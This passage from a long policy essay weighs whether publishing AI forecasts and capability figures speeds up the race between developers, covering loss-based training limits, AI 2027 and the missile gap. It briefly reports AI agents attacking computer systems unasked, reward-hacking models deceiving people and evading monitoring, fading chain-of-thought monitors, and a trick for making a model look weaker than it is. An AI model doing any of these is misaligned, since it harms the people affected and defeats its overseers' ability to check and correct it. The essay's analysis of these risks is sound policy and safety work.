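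Like the semiconductor roadmaps, such a target can direct staff and money. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reported that by the company's own measurements it had reached the intern goal on schedule. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

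Meeting the date is weaker evidence about the pace of research than it seems, because OpenAI wrote the definition and did the measuring. In November, OpenAI's follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that in October its agents had completed, without help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That is consistent with the September announcement, because an intern can have help and need not succeed every time. But the definition is loose enough that OpenAI could probably have announced success a few months earlier or later.

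The goal also predated OpenAI's schedule. The Information described an automated AI researcher as something companies like OpenAI had wanted for quite a while. Other companies were moving in the same direction, and OpenAI's schedule didn't bind them. METR estimated in its October 2026 report that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. Better coding agents would explain fast progress at both companies.

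The dates may therefore have helped OpenAI concentrate its effort, but there is no good evidence that they sped up its research, and none that they made rivals hurry. OpenAI had already commissioned a study of such effects for GPT-4 in 2023.

The second date, March 2028, will be a better test of whether publishing a date causes racing. OpenAI says that its reasons for automating research "do not mean that rapid RSI is necessarily an outcome we should pursue" (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI). If safety work is behind schedule in early 2028, the date will have been only a prediction if OpenAI lets the deadline pass, but it will have caused the racing that critics worry about if OpenAI moves staff from safety to meet it.

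### *Situational Awareness*, *AI 2027* and investors

Two long forecasts have drawn most of the criticism for encouraging an arms race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published one of them, *Situational Awareness*, in June 2024. He argued that by 2027 AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher, that companies would build trillion-dollar computing clusters, and that the American government would eventually take charge. He wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. In the essay, he answered the charge of encouraging a race by arguing that China would compete anyway once it saw what was at stake, and that only a comfortable lead would give the United States time to make AI safe.

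*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how superhuman AI might arrive, with one ending in which the United States and China race and another in which development slows. Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that making frightening outcomes seem unavoidable, and hiding the points at which people could intervene, makes those outcomes more likely. Kokotajlo and colleagues had written that their scenario was "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that they aimed for accuracy. They also hoped to start a debate about how to reach a better future, and offered prizes for alternative scenarios.

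The title of AI 2027 may have had more influence than its forecast. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year, while their median dates were somewhat later. Someone might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI will probably come after 2029. Readers who took 2027 as the expected date would have had more reason to hurry than those who saw the later medians in the footnotes.

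The simplest version of the worry about investors is that someone who hears that AGI is close, but not that it is dangerous, will put money into AI. The corresponding author of a paper on AI timelines had this worry before publishing and later concluded that it hadn't come true, for three reasons:

- Almost everyone who sincerely believed in short timelines was also frightened by them.
- Venture capitalists tended to hear that AI companies' revenue would grow a hundredfold. They then wanted to fund start-ups that build products on existing models, since most of their funds were too small to invest in the leading developers.
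- Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, had no share-price jump that the researcher noticed.

The researcher admitted that the people who got in touch were not a representative sample, and that the largest investors probably already had better information.

Nvidia's share price is weak evidence of how forecasts affect investors. The shares typically moved by about 3% a day at the time, so one day's reaction would have to be around 6% to stand out. In April 2025 that was roughly $160 billion, so a forecast could have added tens of billions of dollars to the company's value without anyone noticing. Any effect of *AI 2027* is especially hard to isolate because it came out on 3 April 2025, the day after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, and Nvidia fell by almost 8% that day. *Situational Awareness* came out on 4 June 2024, and Nvidia rose by about 5% the next day, but the company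 had just presented new products and was about to split its shares, so the rise can't be attributed to the forecast either.

An event study deals with this problem by averaging market movements around many similar announcements. There seems to be no such study of AGI forecasts. The closest, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, examines American bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell on average and stayed lower for weeks. If investors had concluded that an AI-driven boom was closer, yields should have risen, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. So the typical release doesn't seem to have persuaded bond investors that AGI was near, and it would be surprising if an essay had persuaded them more easily than an actual product.

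Investors do react strongly to some news about rivals. On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Nvidia lost 17% of its value, or nearly $600 billion. Investors apparently feared that cheap Chinese models meant less demand for chips. Alphabet and Amazon still planned to invest more after this evidence of a close race. Within two weeks, both had announced large increases in spending for 2025, mostly on AI.

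One documented effect on investors is the fund Aschenbrenner started, also called Situational Awareness, which was managing more than $1.5 billion by 2025. Buying existing shares doesn't directly fund a company, although a higher share price makes it easier to raise more money. The sum is also small compared with AI companies' revenue from customers. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026. Investors could use such sales figures when deciding whether to invest.

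Forecasts plausibly brought some investment forward, particularly before 2025, when investors had less revenue to look at. Sequoia's use of METR's graph shows that investors read such material. The stronger claim that either essay noticeably increased the money available to the leading developers is unsupported.

### What governments did with forecasts

Vice President JD Vance said in a May 2025 interview that he had read *AI 2027*, which makes him its most senior known reader. Asked whether the United States might need to pause, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. He came away worried about both the technology and the race, but there is no sign that the scenario changed American policy. In January 2025, more than two months before *AI 2027* came out, Trump had already ordered officials to remove barriers to American leadership in AI.

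The timing suggests influence more strongly for *Situational Awareness*. In November 2024, five months after it appeared, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Aschenbrenner had used the same comparison, but so had Altman, in his 2015 email to Musk. *Situational Awareness* plausibly influenced the commission, but the commission's existing job of assessing the threat from China is enough to explain its recommendation.

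More recent forecasts have come with calls for restraint. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to METR's report on Anthropic by predicting that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. The group, several of whom had also worked on *AI 2027*, called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also called for a pause and predicted that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

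Such forecasts also reach people with other priorities. The military news site Defense One reported that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year (Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*). An official who already believes that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate the world could take that as a reason to go faster. People have used forecasts of short timelines to argue for a pause, but there is no documented case of a government slowing development because of one.

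Published estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI have had a more visible role in policy debates. Stanford University's 2025 *AI Index* reported that the best American model's lead on Chatbot Arena had shrunk from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had been about seven months behind on average since 2023. The Chatbot Arena figure suggests that the two countries are almost tied, while Epoch AI's estimate suggests that China has consistently trailed by several months. Neither figure includes unreleased models.

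People have used similar estimates to support opposite policies. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that DeepSeek had roughly matched American models that were 7 to 10 months older, and that the United States should tighten its controls on chip exports. That June David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, estimated that China was three to six months behind and cited the small gap in arguing against heavy regulation and strict limits on selling American chips abroad. Both wanted the United States to stay ahead, and Trump called DeepSeek's success a wake-up call for American industry. People therefore did use evidence of a close rival to argue for competing harder, and it is plausible that this evidence strengthened policies the government already favoured.

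A small gap can also support restraint. Lifland and colleagues argue that if an American company soon trained an AI better than the best human researchers, China could probably steal the method and perhaps the model itself. The lead would then be worth little, which makes an agreement with China more attractive. Whether an official draws this conclusion probably depends on whether an agreement seems possible, which an estimate of a seven-month gap can't show.

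Underestimating AI could also be dangerous. Many people found GPT-5 underwhelming when OpenAI released it in August 2025, and Sacks soon argued that predictions of a rapid takeoff to AGI had been wrong. The newsletter Transformer raised concerns that the launch had given officials like him a false sense of security and undone much of the work to prepare governments for AGI.

Todd's later figures suggest that the reassurance was mistaken. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and it stayed on the faster trend after GPT-5. On FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Sacks's reassuring conclusion is documented, but its effect on policy is only plausible. He had opposed heavy regulation before the release, and Congress had considered blocking state AI laws that spring. The bad launch gave opponents of heavy regulation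 a new argument for a position they already held. A published trend across many models could have corrected the impression, since it doesn't depend on reactions to the latest one.

### The missile gap

The Cold War "missile gap" shows how an inflated estimate of a rival can contribute to an arms build-up. By 1961 the Soviet Union had four long-range missiles, though the US Air Force had predicted hundreds. The American public learned of the supposed gap partly from leaks. In late 1957, newspapers described the secret Gaither report, which warned that the Soviet Union might have a significant long-range missile force by 1959. Congress pressed for more missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in the 1960 presidential election.

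Khrushchev knew how few missiles he had, but wanted to look strong. President Eisenhower had good reason to doubt that the Soviet missile force was large, because photographs from secret U-2 spy flights, which began in 1956, had shown no sign of one. But the flights covered only part of the Soviet Union, so he had no proof, and he couldn't explain his doubts publicly without revealing the flights. The intelligence agencies also disagreed. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, gave the highest estimates of the Soviet force, and the Army and Navy gave much lower ones.

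Satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union did not lead the United States in long-range missiles. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap, though the White House quickly played this down. By September, American intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet long-range launchers to between 10 and 25. In October, McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, said in a speech that the United States was well ahead.

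The false estimates helped win support for building missiles. They can't fully explain the size of the build-up, because it continued after officials knew the estimates were wrong. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. By then the programme had contractors, military plans and supporters in Congress, and no president wanted to be accused of creating a real gap. If a false belief about China led the United States to start a huge AI project, correcting that belief later might not stop the project.

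Publishing the truth may also have done harm, because an accurate estimate can alarm the side that is behind even if it calms the side that is ahead. Some historians think that Gilpatric's speech, by publicly exposing Soviet weakness, helped push Khrushchev into placing missiles in Cuba in 1962. This is plausible, though he also wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion.

### Did forecasts run ahead of events?

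If forecasts have been speeding up AI, at least some of them should have predicted faster progress than developers already expected. As a rough check, Todd's October 2026 scoring of 18 months of predictions found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated it the most, along with the public. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were the main exception. They were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in 6 months tended to take 6 to 18.

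| Prediction | What forecasters expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Length of task AI can complete 80% of the time, on METR's measure | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
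| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |

Most of these forecasts can't have served as targets, because developers passed the predicted levels well before the predicted dates. The forecasts are also unlikely to have made developers hurry. Company leaders already expected faster progress than nearly all the forecasters did, so a typical forecast would have given them reason to think they had more time.

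This doesn't rule out an effect through backers. A pension fund that expected almost nothing from AI could have decided to invest after reading even a superforecaster's cautious prediction. Todd's comparison can't show how often that happened.

*AI 2027* is the published forecast most likely to have predicted faster progress than developers expected. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved at 70% to 90% of its pace. That is consistent with the scenario having sped up AI development, but equally consistent with good forecasting by people who knew the industry (Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI). In some respects, events moved faster than the scenario. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research by a factor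 of 1.7 in November 2026, a level the scenario predicted for five months later.

Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given AI a 50% chance of surpassing the best human AI researchers before 2029. The forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier mainly because of METR's report, so in this case the forecast followed the acceleration.

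The largest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. A forecast of 2054 can't have hurried anyone, and OpenAI said a rumour about a rival prompted its sudden effort on the problem.

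## Publishing capability figures in order to slow development

In late 2026, senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic published internal figures in the hope of slowing AI development. They reason that a company that can't see what its rivals are doing may assume they are going as fast as they can, and feel it has to do the same. If it could see them holding back, it could hold back too. One of Fudenberg and Koh's models supports this reasoning, since prompt news of a rival's progress can help the model's two firms keep to a safe pace.

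A handful of AI companies might respond to published capability figures by making an agreement with one another. Election polls have hardly any equivalent effect, because millions of voters can't coordinate in this way.

### The calls for pacing

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote in early September that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring (making AI act as intended, and checking that it does) well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped that companies would slow down voluntarily until shared safety standards were in place. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier.

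Pachocki also wrote that OpenAI was directing its research toward AI that improves itself, because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier. He said this didn't mean that a great acceleration was right for the whole field. An agreement is supposed to help companies in this position, which would prefer a slower race but don't want to slow down alone.

Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive made a more detailed proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that companies should limit the rate of progress so that safety work could keep up, without halting training altogether. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems without being asked to. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were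 too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers, but he now believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei wanted companies to give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries to agree on common standards and limits, and governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else. Amodei warned that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

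On 22 November, Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures, despite his concern about what competitors would learn from them, and proposed common limits. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quickly called on Anthropic and Google to publish theirs, and quoted Ajeya Cotra of METR hoping that other companies would follow. On 4 December, Kaplan released Anthropic's curve, writing that he was "responding in kind". In this documented case, one developer's publication led to another's, but it affected disclosure rather than the pace of development.

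### How a limit on loss would work

A model trained to predict text gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. OpenAI measures loss on internal code that it keeps out of training.

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and that models began to solve open mathematical problems once loss reached about 0.76. Between those two points, the geometric mean probability that models gave the right token rose from 37% to 47%. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, or a probability of about 50%, but he doesn't know what they will be.

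A common limit would combine a threshold with a safety milestone. For instance, developers might agree not to train a model to a loss below 0.70 until they could monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard. After meeting the milestone, they would move on to the next limit. Pachocki's example of a milestone, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Pachocki had reported in September that OpenAI could rely on these monitors less and less.

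Such a limit could take effect soon. Loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months at the rate Cotra and colleagues estimated for 2026, but the same fall would take almost three years at the rate of 2022 to 2025.

The milestone may be harder to agree on than the threshold. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, argued that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and that nobody is likely to find out soon. If he is right, a limit would either last much longer than developers expect or end when they settle for weak evidence.

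Companies also need a way to check that the others are complying. Outsiders who test a released model learn about it too late, since its developer may have crossed the threshold months earlier. Evaluators working inside the company could read the training code and measure a model's loss before training finished. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November, and that he wanted legislation to include them.

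OpenAI's proposal is vaguer about verification. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that Pachocki's post doesn't specify who would judge whether a company had kept to the limit. A further essay, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman on 30 November, also named no outside verifier, although Pachocki had mentioned independent auditors in September.

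OpenAI's chart included an unreleased internal model, so it gave rivals some of the early information that sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But a single chart soon goes out of date, so OpenAI would have to update it regularly or let evaluators warn rivals when a new model approached the threshold.

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan values loss as a research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit. One is that it misses everything a model learns after pretraining. Developers next use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well, such as code that passes its tests. Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists these figures:

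| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly the same loss, but score 130, 133 and 140. A limit based on loss could even block the weaker of two models. If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, the agreement would have ruled out GPT-4.5, which scores 137, but allowed o3, which scores 149.

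These models all date from 2024 and early 2025, when most of the progress came from later training. Mowshowitz observes that the loss of OpenAI's models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell sharply. A limit on loss would therefore have had little effect on progress in 2024, but it might restrain much of the progress companies are making now.

Kaplan also objects that companies could manipulate the measure, for example by changing how they arrange the training or format the test. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its loss is infinite, however capable it is. A subtler version could be enough to make a model appear to comply with a limit. Suppose one token in every thousand contains a Z, and the model gives each of them a probability of one in 10²⁶. That adds about 0.06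 to the average loss, so a model that should measure 0.70 would measure 0.76.

Under a limit, developers would want their models to look weaker than they are, whereas developers who tune models for a leaderboard want them to look stronger. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would probably notice blatant cheating, but they are less sure about honest changes of method. For example, if a company trained models to predict several tokens at once, the usual loss might understate what the models can do.

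Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". A model trained with rewards can find ways to earn them without doing what its developers wanted. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, by the Chinese technology writer 极客慢生活 (2026), cites a 2025 Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to deceive people and evade monitoring. Larsen and colleagues add that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could build more capable systems despite the limit.

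Companies could also keep discovering better training methods while they waited. A company that broke the agreement, or waited until the limit ended, could then use all of these methods at once and quickly make up for lost time. Someone could also steal the methods for a company or country outside the agreement. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit on loss, if a reasonable third party enforces it, because even a temporary delay gives people more time to prepare. They would prefer one that also restricted research into better pretraining methods. Stein-Perlman would rather cap computing power or require a delay before companies use new models.

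### Whose loss is lower?

Each company measures loss on its own code, so OpenAI's 0.76 would not be comparable to a 0.76 from Anthropic. The companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 760. If one developer divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200, the average losses per token are 0.76 and 0.63, and only the second model would appear to have fallen below a limit of 0.70.

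Davidmanheim says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic would reach a simple limit sooner. Several OpenAI employees replied that the company had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment would be easy. The mathematics does seem easy, since dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the difference. Larsen and colleagues also think a third party could easily create a shared test. But the exchange shows how a technical detail can make a proposal look unfair, and in the early-warning model described earlier, suspicion between rivals makes joint action harder.

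Kaplan says that until there is a shared test, people can compare only how fast the two companies' losses are falling. Even this comparison can mislead, because a company that uses 20% more tokens would appear to improve about 17% more slowly.

Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This would cover much of what loss misses, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that loss has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Loss is therefore probably worth including as one of several limits, with evaluators also able to examine what happens after pretraining.

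### Could the same figures make rivals hurry?

A company that reads OpenAI's chart can learn what kind of work is paying off as well as how far ahead OpenAI is. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the figures as rare evidence from a closed lab that pretraining still brings gains. A rival that had moved researchers to other work might move them back. The chart doesn't reveal how OpenAI achieved its recent improvement, but it does reveal roughly when the improvement began and that there is something to find. (The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of the measurement, in which case rivals could be chasing something that isn't there.)

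METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is good evidence that Anthropic took the risk seriously, but companies also have commercial reasons to keep their research secret.

Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, strongly suspected that the removed evidence included Anthropic's loss figures, though he had no inside information. If he was right, Anthropic at first thought the figures too useful to rivals to publish, but changed its mind within a month, after OpenAI had published first.

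Amodei acknowledges that merely being in the lead can also speed up the field, but he argues that a leader can make other companies safer. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. So publishing what a company does about safety might make its rivals compete on safety. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's strategy also induces others to race to superintelligence. Mowshowitz also worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic.

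Google gave little sign of wanting to slow down. In an interview published a week after OpenAI's post, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called being at the frontier a top priority, according to the Chinese news agency 财联社's *谷歌连发“王炸”模型，逆袭背后秘诀何在？* (2026). Google had released four versions of Gemini in about 50 days, but those releases began before OpenAI published its curve, so the curve can't have prompted Google to start them. Kavukcuoglu attributed the faster releases partly to AI helping to build its successors, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

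A common threshold might still appeal to a company that is catching up, because the leader would reach it first and have to wait. But if every company caught up and waited, they would all be roughly level when the limit ended. In the 2013 race model, the pressure to cut back on safety is greatest when companies are roughly level. A limit would therefore need a plan for what happens when it ends, such as a further limit already in place.

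### How to tell which effect is larger

Publishing capability figures could make rivals hurry, but it could also help them agree to slow down. If no agreement follows, only the incentive to hurry remains. Suppose, using invented numbers, that publication makes rivals reach the next level of capability one month sooner, while a successful limit would delay that level by six months. Publication would then slow development on balance only if it raised the chance of such a limit by more than about 17 percentage points.

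The Rupture Brief describes a 7 December interview with MIT Technology Review in which Pachocki was still calling for a stopping point. The figures had led to an exchange of data but not yet to a common limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". So a leading developer can stop for a while, but the loss figures can't have caused this pause because OpenAI published them later.

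The best evidence of restraint would be a company that was ready to cross an agreed threshold but waited, even though waiting put it at a disadvantage. A promise made while the threshold is far away requires little sacrifice. The company's reason for waiting would also matter, because if it had run short of chips or expected a regulator to intervene, it might have waited without the agreement.

Evidence of hurrying would be easiest to find in how companies use their computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* shows how the company allocated its computing power in September. It also reports how much research AI carries out and how well staff oversee AI agents. This gives a baseline from before OpenAI's post. If Anthropic has since moved more computing power into pretraining than it had planned, evaluators could ask whether OpenAI's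 curve was the reason and check whether the computing power came from safety work.

The loss curves would be a poor test at first. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so any improvement in early 2027 would partly reflect decisions they made before November. A rival could also respond with more reinforcement learning, which would raise its models' capabilities without changing their loss. If evaluators found that publishing the figures mainly made rivals hurry, companies could still share them in confidence.

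## Whether to delay or restrict publication

An evaluator could limit what rivals learn from its results by sharing them in confidence, delaying publication, or publishing something less exact than a score. With each option, governments, customers and outside researchers would also learn less or learn it later. A restriction makes sense only if it would prevent enough harm from ordinary publication to outweigh that loss.

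### Four premises

The argument for restriction needs four premises:

1. Developers learn something new from a publication.
2. They act on it.
3. Their action makes AI development faster or less safe.
4. Restricting the publication would prevent this.

Restriction helps only if all four assumptions are true. If each has a 70% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 24%. That could justify a minor precaution, such as a two-week wait, but probably not a restriction that leaves governments uninformed for a year.

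Developers learn little from a ranking of released models, because they can test a rival's model themselves on the day it comes out. They learn more from results about models that a rival hasn't released. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, guessed in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that AI companies typically have a new capability for three to nine months before they announce it. If an evaluator publishes results about the model during those months, rivals can react much earlier. Investors may learn from both kinds of result, since few of them test models themselves.

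Kokotajlo used to think that announcing milestones on the way to AGI would make rivals race harder, but he now expects them to race about as hard as they can regardless. If he is right, no publication could speed them up. But OpenAI's code red and its pause in September 2026 suggest that companies have some slack. A company at full capacity can still change what it works on, and one that has paused can restart sooner.

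Published findings about AI capabilities could also make AI safer if developers act on them. Paul Christiano pointed out in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that developers who underestimate their own systems take too few precautions. A company may protect a model poorly from theft because it underestimates what a thief could do with it, or it may wrongly assume that the model can't tell a test from real use. An outside evaluation that corrects such a mistake could lead to more safety work. The mathematical race models don't settle which effect is larger. Because the Kaggle contests provide evidence about effort, the case that publication makes competitors work harder is stronger than the case that it reduces safety.

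Restricting publication works only if it keeps the information from the people who would react to it. Polls leaked during blackouts, and rumours like the one that prompted OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort would still spread. Without independent figures, developers' claims about themselves could also go unanswered, as Khrushchev's boasts did during the missile gap.

The argument is therefore strongest for detailed results about an unreleased model, which rivals can't easily get in other ways, and weakest for a leaderboard of released models.

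### OpenAI's forecasts about GPT-4

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI tried to estimate how its decisions would affect racing. GPT-4 is now obsolete and the industry has changed a great deal, but few developers seem to have published anything similar.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* uses the term "acceleration risk" for the danger that racing will lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring advanced AI sooner. OpenAI recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions and asked them how changing GPT-4's launch date, publicity or method of sale would affect concrete signs of acceleration. They predicted that delaying the launch by a further six months would reduce acceleration, as would publicizing it more quietly than GPT-3. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety research and testing, partly because of this risk, and did not wait another six.

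OpenAI added that recent launches had shown the limits of quiet publicity, especially when a product offers new capabilities that are easy to use. It didn't name the launches, but ChatGPT is an obvious example. OpenAI had released it as a research preview a few months earlier, and people spread the news themselves.

According to a separate evaluation, GPT-4 would probably affect other countries most by increasing demand there for competing products. That effect would come from customers and wouldn't require foreign developers to learn anything from OpenAI's test scores.

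The study is weak evidence about the size of any effect. OpenAI described its approach as experimental and published none of the forecasters' numbers, so readers can't tell whether the forecasters expected a large reduction or a tiny one. Even with the numbers, nobody could check most of the predictions, because GPT-4 came out on one date with one publicity campaign, and we can't observe what rivals would have done if it had come out that September.

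The forecasters' preference for a delay also concerned the model itself. Holding back a model keeps a product from customers as well as news from rivals, so holding back only a test score while customers use the model would probably have much less effect.

### Christiano's case for sharing

A few months after GPT-4's release, some people who worried about AI takeover thought that measuring models' general abilities might do more harm than good. Christiano, writing at that time, wanted evaluators to share their tests, their results and detailed accounts of what models could and couldn't do. He also favoured sharing some information about how to build agents from language models, even if that information slightly improved on existing methods.

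His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities were 5 to 10 times the costs of the resulting acceleration. He gave several reasons for it:

- People who work with language models already have a good sense of what they can do. Outsiders learn the most from published results, and the people pushing hardest for progress learn the least.
- AI companies were already spending so much that extra enthusiasm would bring diminishing returns, because they would run short of chips and trained researchers. Government policy and companies' own safety policies seemed more sensitive to clear evidence.
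- Many things affect the pace of AI, including hardware, talent and demand from customers, so no single influence is likely to be very large.
- Faster progress now would partly slow progress later, because people would already have made the easy improvements.

Christiano estimated the size of the last point for improvements to AI agents. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day now would later give back half a day, though he thought anything from 0 to 0.9 days was reasonable. He also guessed that an extra day for safety research would be worth about twice as much once AI was very powerful, because researchers could then study the dangerous systems directly. On these figures, the half day regained later is worth as much as the day lost now, so the speed-up has no net effect. If 0.9 days came back, the speed-up would be a clear benefit, and if none did, it would be a pure loss.

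Christiano expected faster AI progress now to be offset by slower progress later if it came from software or from spending on AI itself. He thought that making more or better computing hardware now would speed up later progress too. A forecast that persuades investors to pay for new chip factories could therefore do lasting harm even if his reasoning is right.

The ratio of 5 to 10 also depends on how much people benefit from understanding AI. Christiano believed that realistic improvements in understanding could cut risk by tens of percent. If the reduction is 20%, his ratio implies that acceleration raises risk by 2% to 4%. Someone who accepts that estimate but thinks better understanding would cut risk by only 3% should be unsure whether to share. Nobody has measured how much better understanding reduces risk or how much acceleration raises it.

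Christiano was an interested party because he had helped set up ARC Evals, the evaluation group that later became METR. He acknowledged that it might look suspicious that all his considerations pointed the same way, but said he had supported the group because he already held these views. ARC Evals was more cautious about publishing than he was. When it described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude in August 2023, it left out the transcripts and the details of the agents it had built.

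Part of the argument is weaker now. Much of what Christiano called "later" has arrived, so a day lost in late 2026 is one of the valuable days, and less time remains for a speed-up to be offset by slower progress afterward. AI also does a growing share of AI research, which may relieve the shortage of trained researchers that he expected to slow progress. Christiano called for a pause in 2026. That is compatible with sharing results, because governments are unlikely to support a pause unless they know what the models can do.

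### The case for holding results back

Earlier in 2023, the AI safety company Conjecture had criticised some of Christiano's related views in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. That piece was mainly about research that makes AI more capable, but several of its arguments also apply to publishing results.

"Others would have done it soon anyway" is a weak excuse for publishing. Few researchers work at the cutting edge, so an idea that looks obvious can go unused for a long time. And if every safety researcher relied on this excuse, their small contributions would add up.

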